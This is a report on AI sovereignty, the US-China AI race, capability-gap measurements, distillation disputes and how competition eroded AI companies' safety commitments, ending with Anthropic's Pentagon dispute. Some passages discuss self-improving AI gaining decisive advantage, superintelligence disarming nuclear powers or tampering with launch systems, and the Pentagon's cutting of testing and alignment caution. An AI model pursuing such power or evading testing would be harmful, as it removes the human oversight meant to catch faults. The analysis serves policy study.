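- **India** approved an AI programme in 2024 worth 103.7 billion rupees over five years, or about $1.25 billion. Much of it pays for computing power that Indian start-ups and researchers can rent cheaply. In February 2026 India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supplies that aims to counter China.
- **Canada** set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing power in 2024. It also has Cohere, a model developer in Toronto, which has merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cohere's chief scientist said foreign interest rose after the June order, though she works for a company that gains from saying so.
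- **The United Arab Emirates** agreed with the United States in May 2025 on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirates supply the energy and much of the money, but they need American permission to import the chips.

India's five-year AI budget is about what Anthropic agreed to pay each month to rent computing power from its competitor xAI. India is evidently not trying to build the world's best model with it. The Emirates may end up with more computing power than India or Canada but less freedom to decide how to use it.

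### Protection, or the same ethic on a smaller scale

Many supporters of AI sovereignty see it as a defence against other countries' supremacy. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, told Fortune that sovereignty was a question of democracy and of a fair world order in which no country uses technology to dominate the rest. He did not want two hegemons to each control half the world.

Europeans disagree about whether to join the race. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, responded to the June order by saying that the AI war had begun. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI, much as David Sacks criticises regulators in America. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology law at Oxford, said that the fear of being left behind "plays into the hands" of the companies developing AI. She would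 rather see Europe build smaller, efficient models and form alliances, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points justified an all-out race. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory body, observes that America's version of digital sovereignty now closely resembles China's, with the state asserting control over the companies.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because people use "sovereignty" for two different aims. One is to have an AI service that no foreign government can switch off, which every country could, in principle, achieve without taking anything from the others. A government with this aim can keep its safety rules, since the service only has to be reliable and good enough. The other aim is to have the best model, which only one country can do, and a government pursuing it will start to resent its safety rules,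 as Tugendhat does.

Even a government that wants only technological sovereignty can alarm other countries. China is trying to make its own chips so that nobody can cut off its supply, much as France wants its own models, but many Americans see China's effort as a bid for dominance. Sovereignty also doesn't guarantee that a government will treat its citizens well. Control over data and law lets it protect them from foreign surveillance, but also lets it conduct its own surveillance without a foreign supplier that could refuse to help.

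The June order also worked against the Trump administration's goal of having the world run on American technology, because buyers now know that Washington can withdraw it overnight. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab warned that using this power might increase American leverage for a while but then drive allies to look for alternatives.

### A secure place in the supply network

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that most countries should stop thinking in terms of a race at all. The leading AI companies do compete for a limited market, and commentators describe nations as if they were in the same competition. This is misleading, and it also harms "middle powers" (the paper's term for rich and middle-income countries other than the US and China), because it makes sovereignty seem to mean choosing between Washington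 and Beijing.

The alternative is for a country to find out which parts it depends on, arrange other suppliers, and become good at something others need. No country can produce everything an AI system needs. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, and many are so specialised that only a few companies make them. The Bennett School recommends supporting open models, buying from domestic companies where that builds useful skills, and enforcing competition law so that a few large companies do not control supply. Vietnam, for example, combines a national technology company, research on Vietnamese-language models and foreign partnerships. Britain, by contrast, has chosen AI as an industry in which its companies should grow, but has signalled that it will be more lenient with the dominant firms they have to compete with.

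The Netherlands shows the appeal and the limits of this approach. It has no leading AI model, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so every leading laboratory depends on it indirectly. Dutch users still lost access to Fable and Mythos on 12 June along with everyone else. An essential supplier has leverage only if it is prepared to withhold something. The Dutch government would have hurt ASML, and probably its own security, if it had threatened to stop American chip production over two models that were back in under three weeks.

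Like Jeffrey Ding, the Bennett School expects AI to spread slowly, and it dismisses talk of superintelligence next year as fanciful. On that view, a country has time to find its niche, and a model a few months old will do for most purposes. But if defending a power grid soon requires the newest model within days of its release, a place in the supply network will help only a country that has already negotiated early access. The EU got access to Anthropic's first Mythos model about two months after American organisations did.

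## Is there a race, and would a lead last?

If AI spreads as slowly as the Bennett School expects, the United States and China have less to fear from coming second than many of their politicians think. The most important questions are whether the two countries are racing each other at all and how long a lead would last.

If two countries are racing to lead in AI, we would expect each to spend more when the other does. We would also expect both to want the same goal and hide how they are pursuing it, and their armed forces to buy the resulting technology.

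### Signs of a race

The clearest sign of a race is in military purchasing. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which includes aircraft, boats and their software. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has ordered the armed forces to put AI into a variety of systems because "speed wins".

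China doesn't publish a military AI budget. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET estimated from purchase notices in 2021 that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is now old, but China's latest five-year plan includes finding ways to counter an enemy's unmanned forces. Each military is buying with the other in mind, so in this narrow sense there is an arms race.

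American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese investment to $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), which reports on Stanford University's annual survey of the field. The comparison understates China's spending because it leaves out much of what the state spends and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue. But even five times the Chinese figure would be less than a quarter of the American one.

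The gap in computing power is similar. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, though Epoch's estimates of the number of smuggled chips range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

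A poorer country can still race towards superintelligence, but its government would normally let its laboratories buy the best chips they could get. Graylin points out that Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and that Howard Lutnick's remarks suggested Nvidia had not yet sold them any by spring 2026. The policy makes more sense if Beijing cares more about its own chip makers than about who releases the next model.

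Secrecy is growing, mostly among American companies. Developers released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them without their training code, according to AI Index figures summarised by Fudan University. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models. But these companies also have reason to keep secrets from one another. Many Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models. According to Graylin, Alibaba did this to sell cloud services and DeepSeek did it to attract researchers. If the Chinese government thought these models were decisive weapons, it would presumably stop their publication, just as the United States kept its atomic bomb designs secret in 1944.

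### Different races

Some analysts attribute the mixed signs to the two countries running different races. *Two Loops* (2026), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission paper for Congress, describes the leading American laboratories as betting that superior hardware will produce transformative abilities, and China as following a different national strategy, partly because it has fewer chips. DW (2026) reports on dozens of open Chinese models built on "good enough" technology. Graylin thinks America is sprinting towards AGI while China puts AI into factories, hospitals and other countries' computer systems.

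*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) makes the fullest case for caring more about adoption. China, they write, uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 of its hospitals use DeepSeek's models. Only 40% of American and European firms have adopted AI, often superficially.

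These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A country with 105 million manufacturing workers will buy a lot of robots, and most factory robots make little use of recent AI. Klaassen and McDonald also cite a Chinese "Agent Hospital" where virtual doctors diagnose thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy, but in the original research the patients were simulated too. Jeffrey Ding's finding that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate is a better guide to AI adoption in ordinary offices.

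The view that the two countries are running different races also fits the Chinese government better than it fits Chinese laboratories, several of whose heads say they want AGI. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, called it "a true frontier model". Its size suggests that Moonshot wants more than a model that is good enough. The White House wants the world to adopt American AI, so the two governments do compete for foreign customers.

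Safety rules may help a country win if adoption decides the race. Klaassen and McDonald argue that people will not use technology they distrust, and cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They recommend independent testing and protection for workers. But China gained that trust with much weaker protections for privacy and civil liberties, which suggests that rising living standards contributed more to that trust than safeguards did. The argument still matters for business ethics, because a company that skips a safety test to help its country win might slow adoption if the product fails in public.

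### How far ahead the best American models are

The most fully explained measurement of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI found the abilities that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It then plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date, fitted a line to each group, and measured how much later the Chinese line reached the same level.

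On the resulting scale, a lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks of a difficulty at which DeepSeek V4 solves half. The gap depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
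| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The puzzles and the rewriting tasks are not public, so developers can't easily train for them. DeepSeek's own report used other tests, on which V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

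Other organisations report much smaller gaps. Fortune (2026) describes the AI Index's comparison, which uses Arena, a site where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero, but a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the lead was more than 300 points, which corresponds to about 85%. Chinese models have caught up a great deal at giving answers people like, but votes on chat answers are a poor test of whether a model can break into a network.

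According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released another model in September. The state-owned newspaper doesn't explain how Bloomberg measured the gap. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three months behind.

Epoch AI combines many tests into the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a slightly different comparison for 2026, it found that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

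Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the gap further. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed, and Interconnects put the new gap at perhaps three to five months. But in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found the model significantly worse at cyberattacks than the newest leading models. By late November, the worry had shifted to Chinese models falling behind. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

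Some of the disagreement is about how to calculate the gap. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 in January and 153 in March. The Chinese model beats the January model, which puts China less than six months behind, but it falls short of the March model, which puts China more than four months behind. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a line to each country's models, as CAISI does. All these methods compare released models, so they miss any lead a company has in a model it hasn't released.

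The United States is probably four to nine months ahead on tests that are hard to prepare for. That lead is too short for Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, which is to use six months of it for safety work and still be well ahead.

### How knowledge leaks

Arbel and Tokson argue that a country can't keep a lead in AI for long, because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out why DeepSeek's R1 performed so well. Spies could steal more, since AI companies protect their models less carefully than governments protect nuclear secrets.

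Arbel and Tokson's best example of rivals learning from a leader without spying is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI explained little about how it worked, but researchers had long wondered whether extra thinking time would make models much more capable, and o1 showed that it did. Competitors then knew where to put their effort, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when the leader speeds up, its rivals may speed up too.

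But by the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1. This is typical. According to Epoch's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, though Chinese laboratories matched each advance within about a year. A short lead like this is enough for a company that wants to sell the newest model, but not for a government that wants an ability its rival will never have.

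Arbel and Tokson themselves give two cases in which a lead lasted for decades. The first is stealth aircraft, which the United States had in service in 1983 and China in 2017. The second is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique behind ASML's monopoly in chip-making machines. They think these leads lasted because they depend on factories, enormous investment, and skills that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. AI research, by contrast, spreads through papers, products and people who change employers.

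The distinction is sound, but AI falls on both sides of it. Chip makers use ASML's machines to make the best AI chips, so the American lead in computing power depends partly on one of the two exceptions. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of computing power to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 unless Huawei can get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

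Chinese laboratories compensate by doing more with each chip. Kyle Chan, a China researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that American companies also pursue efficiency, but that it is much more central to Chinese companies' research. Moonshot, for example, built a model that stores each of its internal numbers in four bits instead of the more usual 16, so it needs about a quarter of the memory.

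Arbel and Tokson see even less chance of a lasting lead in the commercial contest, because customers can easily switch to another model. China Daily reports that DeepSeek's newest model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, but these developers are unusually willing to switch. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Many customers still pay more for American models, either for their quality or because they distrust Chinese suppliers.

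### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had earlier described campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

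Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because people have posted a lot of ChatGPT's output online, and a model could learn to call itself ChatGPT from that text.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In May, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had called it a widely accepted industry practice. Graylin adds that American laboratories distil models too, but that nobody can track what they do with a Chinese model after downloading it. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, presented an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its own model.

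The Chinese answer is fair about the technique but doesn't address the fake accounts or how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also gave other explanations, including efficiency. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks distillation may have saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but also finds that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping up with American ones in making algorithms more efficient.

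How long an American lead could last depends partly on how much Chinese laboratories learn from the answers of American models. A laboratory that learns mainly from a rival's answers can follow closely, but will struggle to overtake. If American companies managed to cut off that access, the gap should widen, though a crackdown would achieve little if Chinese laboratories mostly owe their progress to their own research.

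### AI that speeds up AI research

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may take over AI research. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* warns that the first nation with an AI that can do this could gain a growing lead in both attack and defence.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its laboratories build an AI that makes research ten times faster. In the seven months before China builds one too, American laboratories make as much progress as they would have made in almost six years at the old speed. When China's laboratories speed up, they are still seven months behind by the calendar, but the American models are now far more capable. China might also fall more than seven months behind, because automated researchers run on chips and the United States has about seven times as much computing power.

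Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would continue at such a pace. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Each equal gain in AI performance has tended to require multiplying the computing power, so a tenfold increase might bring only one more gain of the same size. The laboratories would also have to wait for new chips, factories and power stations. China could have the advantage in electricity, since by Klaassen and McDonald's figures its demand grew by about 600 terawatt-hours in a year, compared with 130 in the United States. Arbel and Tokson overstate this advantage when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has, because it added only about a third as much.

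They also say that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems started improving themselves, but that doesn't follow. In the example above, the gap stops growing when China speeds up, but it doesn't close. China would catch up only if the American laboratories ran into diminishing returns first.

So far the gap in ability has not clearly widened. At the end of 2025, the best American model was about nine points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch's index. In the months after January 2026, the best closed models averaged eight points ahead of the best downloadable ones. The two comparisons are not quite the same. Laboratories are also only beginning to automate research, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen if they automated nearly all of it.

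Katzke and Futerman warned that a rival might not wait to find out whether a lead would last. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the rival would probably threaten sabotage first.

### What a lead could do against nuclear weapons

Even a large and lasting lead in AI might not let its holder dominate another nuclear power. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power or provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. An attacker would have to find and disable nearly every weapon at almost the same moment, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation, and would risk losing its own cities if the plan failed. The defender could build decoys, move weapons at random, keep its launch systems off computer networks, and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

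Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival, using better sensors to find its weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this possible but doubtful. Submarines can stay hundreds of feet underwater for long periods, and seawater limits how far any useful signal can travel, however capable the system that analyses it. Because of these physical limits, Fearon's side has the better argument about a sudden disarming strike, but the limits offer less assurance against slower dangers, such as years of hidden tampering with the systems that transmit launch orders.

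Deterrence also protects only what a country would risk nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be a serious loss of American influence, and especially serious for the Philippines, but much less severe than the permanent subjection that would make staying ahead outweigh almost anything else.

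The United States has had a monopoly before on a weapon that seemed decisive. It dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. A month before that test, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet spies the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Hiroshima had also shown physicists everywhere that a bomb would work, much as o1 later showed AI researchers that reasoning models would.

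During those four years the United States got less from its monopoly than one might expect. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air rather than threaten to destroy Moscow, partly because he had only about 50 bombs and partly because using them would have meant killing huge numbers of civilians to settle a dispute over one city. A country with a short monopoly on superintelligence might face similar limits. But unlike an atomic bomb, an AI might be able to improve itself, and four years would be a very long time for it to do so.

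### What would settle it

It would be strong evidence that China is racing for superintelligence if Beijing started paying for enormous training runs, ordered laboratories to stop publishing their best models, or let them buy as many Nvidia chips as they could get. There would be more reason to doubt it if Chinese state money keeps going mainly to factories and domestic chips while American companies pull further ahead in computing power. The best evidence of a military race would be purchases that one country speeds up or cancels because of what the other has bought.

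The crackdown on distillation will test whether a lead can last. If Chinese models fall more than a year behind American ones on CAISI's private tests while Chinese laboratories have no access to American models, copying was keeping the gap small and the United States can defend its lead. If they stay less than nine months behind, Chinese laboratories are getting the knowledge in other ways or discovering it themselves.

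For AI that improves itself, a lead is better measured by the difference in ability than by the lag in months, because one side could become overwhelmingly stronger while the lag stayed the same. It would seriously weaken Fearon's argument if a navy could track all of its rival's missile submarines at once, though that navy would have strong reasons to keep the ability secret.

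## What competition has done to companies' ethical commitments

A company could give up an ethical commitment in order to keep its country ahead in AI, even for only a few months, if its executives thought the lead mattered. We have to look at particular promises to find out whether any company has done so.

A convincing case that international competition weakened a company's ethical commitments needs a specific commitment that the company had made sacrifices to keep, a stated reason for weakening it, and signs that competition with another country explains the change better than money or domestic politics does. This is hard to show because a company that wants a contract can say it is helping democracies stay ahead, which sounds better, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without a foreign rival. Timing can help, as can cases where a government tells a company that its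 scruples endanger the country. If the company keeps them anyway and suffers for it, that is evidence against the claim.

### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, after staff protested over Project Maven, Google listed four "applications we will not pursue" in its AI principles: weapons, surveillance that violates accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. Four months later, it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

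The list containing Google's pledge not to use AI for weapons was still on its website on 30 January 2025, according to Jewish World Review, but was gone by 4 February. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that when asked about the change, the company pointed to a new blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". Hassabis and Manyika wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together, including on national security. They also gave a reason unrelated to rivalry, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), that AI had become a general-purpose technology as widespread as mobile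 phones.

Google dropped a costly commitment and gave international competition as a reason in writing, but the timing makes it less clear how much competition mattered. In July 2017, almost a year before Google made the pledge, China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, so China's ambition alone can't explain why Google dropped the pledge. By 2025 Chinese models were much better, and DeepSeek had released R1 only two weeks before Google's decision. But OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had also opened their models to American defence work during 2024, and Google was by then selling cloud services to the Pentagon. Fortune (2025) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the decision. Rivalry with China was probably a real reason, but Google also had commercial and political reasons to drop the pledge.

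Google's new AI principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they no longer include a fixed list of prohibited uses. An engineer who objected to a weapons project in 2019 could point to that list, while an engineer objecting today has to persuade managers that the harm outweighs the benefit.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its models for "military and warfare". The Intercept then reported that OpenAI had removed those words. OpenAI still banned people from using its tools to develop weapons or hurt anyone. The company said it had wanted clearer rules, and that its mission was compatible with some national security work, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, protect open-source software from attack.

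OpenAI did not mention China at the time. It did that December, when it agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons company, on defences against drones. In their joint announcement, the two companies described an accelerating race between the United States and China. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, which covered warfighting as well as office work.

OpenAI first loosened its ban on military use, then found military customers, and talked about the AI race afterwards. That looks more like a company seeking new business than one setting its scruples aside for its country, although its executives may have been thinking about China without saying so. The old ban was also very broad. Read literally, it could have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to summarise patients' records, so loosening it was not necessarily an ethical loss.

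### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has any of them. Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with such abilities first.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some protections may also depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

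Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, included a narrow exception for loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a "rogue state" was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 wording fits the claim about national rivalry well, but the 2024 wording would apply just as much to another American laboratory.

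The reasoning behind these clauses is that one company's restraint does little good once the danger already exists. If anyone can use a competitor's model to learn how to make a nerve agent, withholding a similar model protects few people. This is sometimes right, but a second unsafe model does add risk, because it gives criminals another tool and may be better at some steps than the first. Standards could also sink to those of the least careful developer, because each company can justify lowering its own by pointing to another that already has.

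OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent that, but the company itself judges whether it has met them. These clauses are evidence of what companies are prepared to do under competition, but a company that never uses its clause has not set aside any ethical commitment under it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of ability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

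On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy, which drops the promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. Anthropic promises a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and some outside review. Semafor describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

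Anthropic is the clearest case of a company citing competition as its reason for dropping an ethical commitment, but the case is much weaker evidence about competition between countries. Anthropic was arguing about developers in general, and if the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind, American companies would be the first to overtake it during a pause. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. A law binding every American laboratory would deal with much of that problem, though China would still be a worry during a long pause.

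Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thought specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep training, which helps a company keep its customers, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year. People who had relied on the promise, including staff who joined because of it, had reason to feel let down whichever motive was strongest.

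The new policy still allows for a delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Time reported that the company promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix. The promise to delay now applies mainly when the company would lose least by keeping it. This roughly fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer can be careful without falling behind only when it is well ahead of its rivals.

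### Hegseth's directive

The American government has put speed ahead of caution more bluntly than any company. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It was one of three memos on AI and innovation issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

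Hegseth's memo presents military AI as a contest with other countries. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes its statement that the armed forces must "build on" their lead over America's adversaries. In a passage quoted at length in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and that commanders should treat how fast they learn and adopt new systems as decisive. He concluded by telling them to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

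Hegseth was comparing two risks, and did not say that alignment is unimportant. He stated the comparison as a general rule. It may well be right for software that predicts when a truck needs new brakes, but it is much less obviously right for software that picks targets, where a fault can kill the wrong people before anyone notices it. In a speech a few days later, reported by Air University, he listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department would treat as operational risks and was "blowing up". The magazine Inkstick objected that the strategy measures success by how quickly the armed forces adopt AI and not by whether it works. Hegseth would presumably answer that an army learns what works by using it, but if the army cuts back on testing, some of that learning will happen in combat.

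In the memo, Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, under a heading that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". A supplier with stricter limits would have to give them up or lose the business. A government's belief that it is in a race could therefore change a company's ethics even if the company didn't share that belief.

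### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the supplier that refused. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails, gives the best account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic allowed them uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

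In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of citizens. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy scattered records of people's movements and purchases and have AI combine them into a profile of every citizen.

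Better technology might remove Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. It would make the objection to surveillance stronger, because that one is about citizens' rights.

On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its new safety policy, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree to provide Claude without limits. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military can't do without it. On the 26th, Amodei said that Anthropic could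 not "in good conscience" agree.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Both men wrote that a technology company was trying to dictate to the armed forces, and neither mentioned China. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

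OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. It accepted all lawful uses but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The contract tied those limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Anthropic's, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

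Even so, many people in the industry took Anthropic's side. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade groups also filed in support.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

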